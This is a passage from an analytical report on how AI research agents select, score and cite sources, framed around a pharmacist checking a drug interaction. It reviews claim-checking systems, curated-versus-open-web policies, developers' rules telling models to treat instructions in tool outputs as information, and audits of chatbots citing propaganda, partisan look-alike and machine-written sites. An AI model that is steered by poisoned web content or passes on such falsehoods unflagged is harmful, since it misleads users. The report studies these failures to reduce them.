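The system then splits the answer into individual claims and passes each one, with the abstract it cites, to an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The model labels the abstract as supporting the claim, contradicting it or offering no evidence. Supported sentences appear in green and contradicted ones in red. If the pharmacist hovers over a sentence, they see its label and the closest sentence in the abstract, so they can overrule the system without searching the paper themselves.

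The checker doesn't need to know any pharmacology, because it only compares two texts. Košprdić and colleagues argue that this is why a small specialised model can beat a much larger general one. They report results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a model raises false alarms and when it misses cases:

| Test | F1, all labels | F1, contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| 122 held-out pairs from the dataset used in training | 0.88 | 0.82 |
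| HealthVer, a set of health claims from web searches about COVID-19 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.24–0.39 |
| Whole system on 178 biomedical questions | 0.81–0.85 | 0.12–0.24 |

On the held-out pairs, three GPT-4 models scored between 0.79 and 0.81. According to the paper's abstract, the checker beat GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the results section compares them on the held-out pairs. The checker's drop on HealthVer shows how much its performance depends on text that resembles its training data.

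The results for contradictions are worrying because those are the cases where the pharmacist most needs a warning. In tests of the whole system, at most 19% of the claims the checker marked as contradicted had the same label in the reference set, and the checker missed more than half of the reference set's contradictions. These figures are shaky because GPT-4 and GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, and both had done worse than the checker at finding contradictions in the held-out pairs. Still, the developers acknowledge that contradictions remain a weakness.

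One of the errors they analysed concerns a claim that the most common side effects of the drug semaglutide are cardiovascular. The abstract listed gastrointestinal ones, but the checker labelled the claim "no evidence", apparently because the abstract was full of doses and trial numbers and did not explicitly contradict it. A patient might miss this mistake, though a pharmacist would probably spot it.

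Even a perfect checker would leave two gaps. It tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the source is right. If someone added the blog to the collection, the checker should mark "safe at ordinary doses" green. The checker also can't flag what the search missed. For 42 of the 178 questions, the system retrieved none of the ten abstracts that experts had selected. Its answers matched the experts' conclusion 81% of the time when it worked from the experts' abstracts and 71% of the time when it found its own. The collection contains only abstracts and ends in February 2024, so it would lack a dose reported only in a paper's full text or a warning issued last month.

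### VeriTrace: scoring sources and recording disagreements

While VerifAI checks an answer after the model has written it, the research agent in *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds a record as it works. It keeps a map of the concepts it is investigating, with a list of what it still needs to find out about each. A language model reads every retrieved page, extracts the findings, and scores the page from 1 to 5 for relevance and separately for credibility, using criteria adapted from a checklist that librarians teach.

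The two scores determine what the agent does next. If the blog gets 5 for relevance and 2 for credibility, the agent looks for authoritative sources to check the claim and might find the regulator's page. If a page is relevant and credible, the agent searches more sources like it. If it can't access a page, it tries another type of source.

When the regulator's advice conflicts with the blog's, the system writes an entry recording the point at issue, the old and new claims, which one it kept, and why. The reason is usually the source's authority, date or type. The entry is similar to the last row of the pharmacist's table, but it also lets a reader see how the agent settled the conflict and disagree with its decision.

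The system also stores each finding with a verbatim quotation and the page's address, and no model rewrites these entries afterwards. The writing model then gets two to five entries for each point it has to make in the report.

Zhao and colleagues tested VeriTrace on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. A judge model compares each report with an expert's, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. With the same underlying model, VeriTrace scored 52.60 and its strongest rival, WebWeaver, scored 50.77. VeriTrace steers its search with a signal that combines the page scores with signs of blocked access and unexpected findings. When the developers removed this signal, the agent made 22% more searches and its score fell by about two points.

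VeriTrace's citation accuracy was less impressive, at 68% in the version above and 73% with a stronger model, compared with about 78% for both Google's research agent and a version of WebWeaver that used a different model. The stronger version of VeriTrace produced far more usable citations per report than either, about 236 against roughly 166, so its accuracy may be lower partly because it tries to cite more. But storing exact quotations evidently doesn't prevent the writing model from misusing them. It makes misuse easier to find, since a reader can compare the sentence with the stored quotation.

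These results also don't show whether the credibility scores were accurate. A better report suggests the scores helped overall, but a polished blog by a confident author could still score well. Zhao and colleagues write that their system can't fully prevent citations from drifting from their sources, and that people should check its output before using it in medicine, law or finance.

### Where a record comes too late

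Queries that contain patient details would still need approval before they go out, because a record can't undo a leak. This would cause few interruptions, since most queries contain nothing private.

Disclosure also depends on someone having time to read it before the answer is used. The pharmacist can open the record before advising the patient. But if the agent itself could change the dose in the patient's file, the change might take effect before anyone had read the entry about conflicting sources. In that case the agent should get approval before changing the dose, although it could still read sources without approval.

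Finally, the record needs protection because it may contain everything the pharmacist asked about a patient. Marchal and colleagues warn that provenance data could become a tool for surveillance. A hospital that keeps records to trace withdrawn preprints has to decide who may read the records and when to delete them. If it kept the addresses and quoted passages for years, it could delete the text of the conversation much sooner and still find the affected answers.

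## The case for vetted sources only, and the case for leaving the choice to the model

Asking first and disclosing everything both need an attentive user. A pharmacist who clicks "yes" out of habit, or who never opens the record, gets little from either. Two other policies take the decision away from the user. Under a vetted-sources policy, an employer or developer decides in advance what the agent may read. Under the other, the model decides while it works. People who favour vetted sources want someone accountable, with enough time to judge the sources properly. People who favour the model's judgement reply that nobody can judge a source well before knowing the question.

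### Ways to restrict what an agent reads

The simplest restriction is a list of allowed sites, like the one in OpenAI's sample request about semaglutide. A hospital could list the drug regulator, a poison centre and thirty journals. The agent searches the live pages, so if the regulator issues a warning, the agent can read it the same day without anyone updating the list.

A curated corpus is a stored collection of selected documents, such as the 25.5 million PubMed abstracts that VerifAI searches. Because the agent reads stored copies, the hospital knows exactly which documents the agent could have read, and the agent searches the same documents if the question is asked again. But the copies become outdated, so the corpus lacks new warnings until its next update and can still include papers that journals have since retracted.

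A third option is to extract individual facts from the documents and grade them for reliability. The pharmacist's agent would receive a record such as "drug A, 50 mg, with drug B, 14 patients over 75, blood level doubled" instead of a paper, along with a score for how reliably the system extracts each kind of fact.

### The publishers' argument

Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, argues in *Misinformation at machine speed* that the reliability of an AI research tool depends on its content as well as its performance. Anyone can contribute to the open internet, whereas a journal has experts review a paper before publication and can correct or retract it afterwards. The guide reports an August 2025 count of the sites chatbots cite most often. Wikipedia, Reddit and Forbes led for ChatGPT, and Reddit came first for Google's AI and Perplexity.

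Elsevier sells the kind of content it recommends, and some of its advice suits a company with a large paywalled archive. For example, it tells researchers that the fewer full-text articles a tool has, the less confidence they can have in its answers. Its evidence is also mostly about opinions. The finding that peer review matters most for trust comes from a 2015 questionnaire, and the finding that only 22% of researchers rate current AI tools as trustworthy comes from Elsevier's own survey. The guide doesn't compare the accuracy of answers from curated and open sources, which would settle the matter. Its count of cited sites also isn't limited to scientific questions, and Reddit may be a good source for other questions, such as which headphones to buy.

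The guide is more useful as a checklist for anyone compiling a collection. It recommends asking who decides what goes in, how often the collection is updated, and whether it includes preprints. Elsevier accepts that preprints can serve some research purposes if readers assess their quality. In a poll the guide cites, 27% of science professionals didn't know which scientific content their organisation's AI systems used. A pharmacist who didn't know this might think "no interaction found" covers all published research when it covers only one publisher's journals.

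### VerifiedLab: records with a reliability score

Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifiedLab*, built a collection of graded records for perovskite solar cells, whose efficiency depends on many details of how a laboratory makes them. A paper on these cells usually describes several devices, with the best efficiency in a table, the recipe in the methods section and the stability test in a supplementary figure. A language model can copy all the numbers correctly and still attach a layer to the wrong device. In the pharmacist's case, the equivalent error would be a record that lists a doubled blood level under 50 mg when researchers measured it at 100 mg.

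Experimentalists first wrote a 97-field form for describing the best-performing device in each paper. A model called the generator reads the paper and its supplement and fills in the form. It follows written rules on how to choose the device, which evidence to prefer and when to leave a field empty, and it must not fill gaps from general knowledge. A second model, the verifier, then checks the form field by field. Under its rules, it should accept two names for the same chemical, or compatible units, but reject a reversed ratio or a value that belongs to another device.

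To test the generators, Yao and colleagues ran 18 models on 100 papers that experts had already annotated. An empty form would have scored 36.4%, because many fields are correctly left empty. The strongest models recovered most of each record, but for most of the commercial models the most common error was a wrong value rather than a missing one. When a paper didn't specify a condition of a stability test, they tended to invent it. Stronger models made fewer of these errors, but strong and weak models struggled with the same fields. Better models may therefore not make curation unnecessary, although extracting 97 details is harder than answering most questions.

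The written rules helped the verifiers a lot. Three OpenAI models already agreed with the experts on most fields, and with the rules they disagreed on only a few decisions in every thousand, though many decisions are easy because both values are blank or nearly identical. Yao and colleagues also tested ten smaller, openly available models from four families. In three of the families, the smallest model with the rules beat the largest without them. The rules mainly stopped verifiers from rejecting correct values in unfamiliar wording, so they didn't help two models whose fault was accepting wrong values, which is more dangerous for a collection meant to keep errors out.

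Yao and colleagues then ran the system on 10,258 peer-reviewed papers published between 2021 and April 2025. GPT-5-mini filled in the forms, then it and o3, another OpenAI model, judged every field. Their judgements produced an accuracy score for each category of field, and these scores accompany the records. Scores were near the maximum for bibliographic data and electrical measurements, lower for the layers and the synthesis, and lowest for stability. The two judges' scores differed by less than one point in every category.

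That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The verifiers could compare each value with an expert's answer in the earlier tests, but not for nearly all of the 10,258 papers. One of the judges was also grading the output of the same model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that experts check a sample of the finished records.

In the proposed design, category scores determine what an agent may use. A "librarian" agent answers queries with records, their sources and their scores. A gate admits only categories that score above a threshold, and a "critic" agent strikes out any claim that rests on an unreliable category. The worked example is a dialogue that Yao and colleagues wrote as an illustration, in which a team of agents drafts an improved recipe for a cell and the critic removes one clause. They describe this part of their work as a design sketch and report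 no experiment in which agents that read the records gave better answers than agents that read the papers or searched the web.

Yao and colleagues did test whether the records contain useful information. The records reproduced known patterns, such as lower efficiency in larger cells. Models trained on recipes published up to 2023 also predicted the efficiencies of 858 devices from 2025 better than guessing the average. But these forecasts drew on the synthesis fields, which they elsewhere call one of the two weakest categories, so they applied their own rule rather loosely.

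The scores estimate how accurately the system extracts what a paper reports, not whether the paper is right. The system relies on peer review for that, and peer review sometimes fails. VerifAI's labels also don't show whether a paper is right.

### What developers ask of a model's judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, first published in January 2026, makes the fullest case for judgement. Anthropic concedes that clear rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation. But rules often don't cover a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and let the model weigh them, as an employer would with an experienced professional. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson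 who contrasts applying broad principles with following specific rules "mechanically".

Anthropic also argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its behavior more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to put protecting itself above helping. A model trained never to mention preprints might learn something similar. This objection applies to rules trained into the model, but not to most site lists, because a hospital that filters search results doesn't change the model's character.

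As of June 2026, the constitution classed search results as "conversational inputs", along with documents and other tool outputs. Anthropic wants Claude to use good judgement about them. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Claude should treat any instructions in a search result as information about the page, not as commands.

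OpenAI has had a similar rule about instructions since the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under that rule, models were to assume that tool outputs contain untrusted data and to treat any instructions in them as information. The rule is part of what OpenAI calls the chain of command, which ranks the company's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's.

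OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to "exercise good judgment" when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be open about what they know and don't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as a firmer default. A user can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. So the model shouldn't give the blog extra weight because the pharmacist seems to hope that the two drugs are safe together.

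Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rule about untrusted text has probably survived in some form. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The same gap would matter for sources, since it is much harder to say how a model should treat a careful preprint with 14 patients than to tell it to distrust a bad website.

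The rule about instructions also doesn't cover what a model should believe. "Safe at ordinary doses" is a claim, not an instruction, so a model can refuse every command on the blog and still repeat its error. Anthropic's sentence about unreliable websites covers claims, but it includes no guidance on how to recognise such a site or how sceptical to be.

### Weighing a source without obeying or discarding it

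The best argument for judgement is that a weak source still carries some information. Suppose the preprint on patients over 75 is the only report that the pharmacist's two drugs interact. Before reading it, the model puts the chance of an interaction in this age group at 5%. Suppose also that such a preprint is ten times as likely to appear if the interaction is real as it is if there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that factor:

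$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 10 \approx 0.53$$

Odds of 0.53 correspond to a probability of about 34%. An agent that discards the preprint stays at 5%, and one that fully accepts its claim goes to nearly 100%. If a missed interaction is ten times as bad as a blood test that would prevent the harm, the test is worth ordering at 34% but not at 5%. The pharmacist can therefore reasonably order the test because of the preprint without believing its claim.

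But the model has to supply the factor of ten. A blog post might deserve only 1.5, which would raise the chance to 7%. If five bloggers had copied the claim from one another and the model counted them as independent, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at 29%. The pharmacist would see much the same sentence in the answer either way. The argument therefore depends on how well models tell good sources from bad.

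In medicine, human oversight is also supposed to back up the model's judgement. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that, from November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires qualified human oversight when customers use Claude for decisions that affect health. Customers must also tell the people affected that they use AI. The pharmacist would still decide on the dose, but only from the information the agent had chosen to pass on.

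### What each side replies

Supporters of vetted sources answer that nobody can inspect a model's judgement in advance. A hospital's drug committee can read a list of thirty journals in a few minutes and see what it leaves out, but it can't look up how much weight a model gives to preprints. The published documents don't help much, because they describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and according to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

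Developers can at least test behaviour. OpenAI checks its models against individual clauses of the Spec with short invented conversations, some of which include messages from tools. Each comes with a description of a compliant response, which helps another model grade the answer. A hospital could build a similar set of questions with planted weak sources. The results would cover only the situations it thought to test, and it would have to repeat the tests often because both the Spec and the models change. OpenAI issued versions of the Spec on August 18 and October 29, 2026. New models also behave differently, which is why Yao and colleagues fix the exact version of every commercial model they use.

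The committee could also quote Anthropic, which writes that firm rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Advice on drug doses meets the first condition and may well meet the other two. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude restrict Claude's default behaviour, and wants Claude to follow an unusual restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. A closed list is therefore compatible with the constitution, even though Anthropic generally prefers judgement.

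Supporters of leaving the choice to the model reply that a list also depends on judgement. Its compiler chose the sources before knowing the question and may have made mistakes. If the compiler forgot the poison centre, the answers will not show that it is missing. Written rules can also be wrong. In VerifiedLab, defects in the rules made the verifiers worse on two fields, and the developers found and corrected those defects. This also supports the case for vetted sources, because a person can find and rewrite a faulty line in a rule much more easily than they can correct a model.

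They also point out that a list doesn't remove the need for judgement. Articles in two listed journals can conflict, and the model still has to select the one that fits a 78-year-old patient. Even VerifiedLab relies on language models to extract the facts and grade the extraction.

Some of this disagreement comes down to numbers. Let *f* be the chance that an open search brings in a false claim that the list would have kept out, and *a* the chance that the model adopts it. Let *m* be the chance that an important true finding exists only outside the list, and *u* the chance that the model finds it and uses it properly. If an adopted falsehood costs *H* and a missed finding costs *M*, the closed list is better when

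$$f\,a\,H > m\,u\,M$$

With the made-up values *f* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4, *m* = 0.02 and *u* = 0.8, the list is the better choice unless a missed finding does at least 7.5 times as much harm as a false one. With a more discerning model that adopts only one false claim in ten, the threshold drops to about 1.9. Better models therefore strengthen the case for open search, and a hospital with an older or cheaper model has more reason to keep a list. One policy won't suit every question, because *m* is close to zero for an old pair of drugs but could be large for a drug that came onto the market last spring.

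### If the only report is a preprint

Suppose again that the preprint, posted in March 2026, is the only report of the interaction. What the pharmacist learns then depends on the policy:

| Policy | What happens to the preprint | What the pharmacist could miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of official sites and journals | The agent never sees it | The interaction, until a listed site covers it |
| The same list plus the preprint server | The agent can read it, along with every other preprint on the server | How weak the evidence is, unless the model points it out |
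| Stored collection last updated in February 2026 | The agent never sees it | The interaction, and any official warning issued since February |
| Graded records from journal articles only | The agent never sees it | The interaction, even if the records are flawless |
| Model's judgement | The agent may find it and gives it whatever weight the model chooses | The interaction, if the model doesn't search or dismisses the paper; the weakness of the evidence, if the model overrates it |

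The delay under the stricter policies can be long. VerifiedLab's collection ended in April 2025, about a year and a half before Yao and colleagues described it. It can also take months for a preprint to be published in a journal, and some never are.

Nobody can tell in March whether the preprint is right. If it is wrong, the closed list does much better in the same table. The pharmacist who uses the list keeps to the correct dose, while one whose agent overrated the preprint may cut the dose and leave the patient undertreated.

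How much harm a closed list does depends largely on how the agent reports a gap. "No interaction is known" would be false if the preprint is sound, and would discourage the pharmacist from looking further. "None of the permitted sources covers patients over 75" would be true whether or not the preprint is right, and might prompt a blood test or a call to a specialist. A hospital could require the second wording. It could also run a separate search outside the list and show the titles to the pharmacist but not to the model. The pharmacist would then know that a preprint exists, and the agent's answer would still rest only on vetted sources.

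## How unreliable the open web is as a source

Whether a hospital should confine its agent to a closed list depends partly on *f*, the chance that an open search brings in a false claim that the list would have kept out. The earlier value of 0.3 was made up, and a real one is hard to measure because someone would have to check every claim on every page the agent fetched. Auditors usually use easier methods. They record which sites a system cites and look up those sites' ratings, or they ask about known falsehoods and count how often the system repeats them. The share of bad results ranges from about 2% to about 50%, depending on the method.

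### How false text reaches an agent

Plenty of false text comes from honest error, like the blogger's mistake about the pharmacist's two drugs. A page can also be correct when written but outdated by the time an agent finds it, or correct only for a different place. US election information can easily mislead in both ways, because deadlines and ballot procedures differ between states and change with every election. States United Democracy Center (2026), a US elections organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the systems directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In *AI and Elections*, it warns that a voter who gets information for the wrong year or state could miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

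Other publishers conceal who they are by running websites that look like local newspapers but exist to promote a party or candidate. Their individual claims may well be accurate. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a network whose articles linked to voting records and mainstream news reports, but ten of its sites each promoted a single candidate. An agent could check every sentence on such a site, find no error, and still give the reader a one-sided selection of facts.

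Some publishers seem to write mainly for AI systems. The Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that aggregate pro-Russian propaganda, may have been built for this purpose, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, warns that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research which found that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) more often than sites with misinformation do, so an agent may be able to read an imitation of a newspaper but not the newspaper itself.

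The fourth route needs no intent to deceive anyone. A model invents a detail in one machine-written page, and other machine-written pages copy it.

### The Google update that never happened

In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), Lily Ray, a specialist in search rankings, recounts asking the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field in 2025. Its answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" to Google search. Ray knew at once that there had been no such update, partly because Google hadn't named its core updates in years. Both of the answer's citations led to marketing agencies' blog posts that she judged to be machine-written. Months later, answers from ChatGPT and Google's own AI features still described the update as real.

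Ray's working theory is that one model makes up a detail, and other sites' automated systems rewrite the article without checking it. Each rewrite gives the next system another page to copy. Eventually an agent that searches for the update finds several pages that agree, and it may count them as independent evidence because nothing on them shows that they share an origin.

An agent can guard against false reports by looking for the primary source. Google announces its core updates, so an agent should doubt one that appears only in blog posts. When Ray published her own fake story about an update in January 2026, ChatGPT repeated it but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented the story as fact within 24 hours.

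These incidents all come from one trade, and people who write about search rankings probably automate more of their writing than most. To find out how common machine-written sources are, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment. One question, much like the pharmacist's, was whether it was safe to combine the drugs Zofran and bisacodyl. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

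The true share may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as machine-written, and it missed about 31%. But they didn't test whether the cited pages were accurate, and a machine-written page can be correct, especially if someone checks it before publication.

The data also suggest that blocking the worst sites by name wouldn't help much. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. The other machine-written pages came from a very large number of less-cited sites, many cited only once. A list of permitted sites would exclude most of these pages, along with any good ones from the same obscure sites.

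### Partisan sites that look like local news

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, published an audit of chatbots' election answers in *Politico* on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that looked like local news. The chatbots disclosed that a site they cited was partisan in only one answer. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text itself.

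ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. These figures imply only 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer shifts a chatbot's rate by about four points. The smaller gaps between chatbots may therefore be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period.

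NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown also points out that *Politico* didn't replicate the audit. The prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had already identified, so they were probably questions that a partisan site had covered, and the rate for all election questions could be much lower. Still, when chatbots did cite a partisan site, they almost never told the reader what it was, and that finding doesn't depend on how common such sites are.

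A month later, NPR found something similar with a different network, 37 websites identified by the security firm VisionHeight. The sites were all set up on September 15 and mostly promoted Democrats. NPR asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about ten competitive congressional races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and in 17 of those it cited a site posing as a local news outlet. One of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT ranked McCann first for having the most detailed published plan and cited the Beacon. NPR couldn't establish who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

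Gemini cited none of the 37 sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. In NewsGuard's earlier audit, it cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers. The two tests used different sites and questions, and chance may also have played a part because NPR asked each question only once. Google may also have changed Gemini between the tests, as it has changed its election answers before. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in incognito mode and gave only links.

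### How raters judge the cited sources

Other auditors rate everything a system cites instead of looking for particular sites. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They asked chat assistants about each claim both as a fact-checker testing it and as a believer seeking support for it. Then they looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 sites, and classed government sites and research publications as credible.

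| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |

Although 28.6% of GPT-5's sources fell short of a credible rating, only 2.0% counted as non-credible. The rest of that 28.6% presumably had intermediate ratings such as "mixed", the category that Vykopal and colleagues used for social media. They also excluded sites without a rating. An unrated site isn't necessarily unreliable, since raters of news media may never have looked at a small hospital's website or a specialist society's guidelines.

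*SourceBench* (2026), a test of the sources behind AI answers, scores them from 1 to 5 on several criteria. On accuracy, a source scores 5 if it backs its claims with primary sources, 3 if its claims are plausible but lack evidence, and 1 if they are demonstrably false. A blog that says without evidence that two drugs are safe together might get a 3 from a scorer who doesn't know the claim is false.

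GPT-5's conversations included a disinformation source more often than Perplexity's did, probably in part because GPT-5 cited over three times as many sources. GPT-5 did much better in its slower "thinking" mode, where 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible. Newer models may have improved further.

Source credibility also varied by subject. Of GPT-5's sources on health, 0.9% were non-credible, compared with 3.4% on climate change. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Those 130 were a small share of the roughly 28,700 sources the assistants cited over the whole test.

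*Sources of Truth* (2026) found that the systems relied mainly on established types of source when answering mental health questions. Of 10,959 citations in answers to English questions, 22.6% went to government sites, 22.6% to commercial health sites and 21.6% to academic sources. Only 3.0% went to social media and video. But for questions about medication, commercial health sites received 33.7% of citations, their highest share for any type of question. These sites may be accurate, but a pharmacist would probably prefer information from the regulator.

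Experts who judge sources individually can be much harsher than ratings of whole sites. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 187 answers based on web search. They flagged about 10% of the 1,088 cited sources as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and 35% of the answers cited at least one flagged source. Of 262 answers based on a curated collection, 6% cited a flagged source, but the two rates aren't comparable because reviewers assessed the curated articles only on whether they were up to date.

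### Is an agent worse than a search engine?

A pharmacist without an agent would probably use a search engine, so an agent's bad sources matter less if Google would have shown similar ones. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the search engines returned 10.3 links. About 37% of all the sites appeared only in the AI engines' results.

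The sites the AI engines cited were no more credible overall. Bing scored highest, four of the AI engines fell between Bing and Google, and Gemini came last. But Zhang and colleagues also used Media Bias/Fact Check, and the details make their ranking less convincing. Bing did well largely because 28% of the sites it returned were bing.com itself and 9% were cambridge.org. Gemini did badly partly because 41% of its citations went to Wikipedia, which scored slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more than the raters do would rank the engines differently. The most common queries were also about entertainment, society and sport, so the results may not carry over to medicine. Still, the study shows that citing fewer pages didn't make the AI engines' selection clearly better.

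A test of whole answers had a more encouraging result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots. NPR entered them into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines showed.

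One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. To count as debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed to do this with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

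To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's response as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine passed if even one relevant link on its first page did not uncritically repeat the false claim, yet the chatbots still failed less often. AI summaries failed more often than the search engines overall, but Google's debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which a summary appeared.

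The chatbots did better even though they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as the search engines linked to them. They sometimes seemed to handle those sources well, as when ChatGPT warned that the figures for a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media. But the sources may still have made some answers worse. State-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in answers where it succeeded.

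Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. If such queries are rare, the good news about chatbots is also limited. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 narratives, and a correction is more likely to exist online for prominent propaganda than for an obscure mistake about two drugs.

### Why the figures differ

| Test | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
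|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, October 2026 | Ten congressional races that a partisan network covered | Answers citing the network | 51% for ChatGPT, 0% for Gemini |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Elections, with prompts involving 12 partisan sites | Answers citing a partisan look-alike | 48.2% |
| *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* | Public information | Web-search answers with a source that an expert flagged | 35% |
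| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Foreign falsehoods | Chatbot answers that failed to debunk the falsehood | About 25% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health and the environment | Cited pages classified as machine-written | About 16% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Claims from fact-checking articles | Rated sources that were non-credible | 0.7–2.3% |

Some of these figures are shares of answers and others are shares of sources. In the same data, the expert reviewers found problems with about 10% of sources but 35% of answers, because each answer cited several sources. The share of answers is usually more relevant to the pharmacist, since one bad source can spoil an answer.

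A chatbot can cite a bad source without repeating a falsehood. It may cite a propaganda site to debunk it, for example, which an audit of sources would count as a failure. A chatbot can also cite sources often and still get the answer wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 ranked second of six models for how often it cited a source but fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked last for citing and third for accuracy.

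Some headline figures combine several kinds of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". Nearly 36% of all the election answers contained a factual error, so much of the 90% must reflect judgements about bias and sources, on which reasonable graders may disagree.

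According to NewsGuard's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. In 2024 they repeated false claims in about 26% of the questions they did answer, so roughly half of the apparent increase came from answering more questions.

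The auditors' choice of questions probably has the largest effect, because some subjects have very little reliable coverage, a gap researchers call a data void. NPR asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates covered by one of the partisan sites, and ChatGPT cited that site every time. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Google blamed data voids when a BBC journalist got its AI to repeat a story he had invented.

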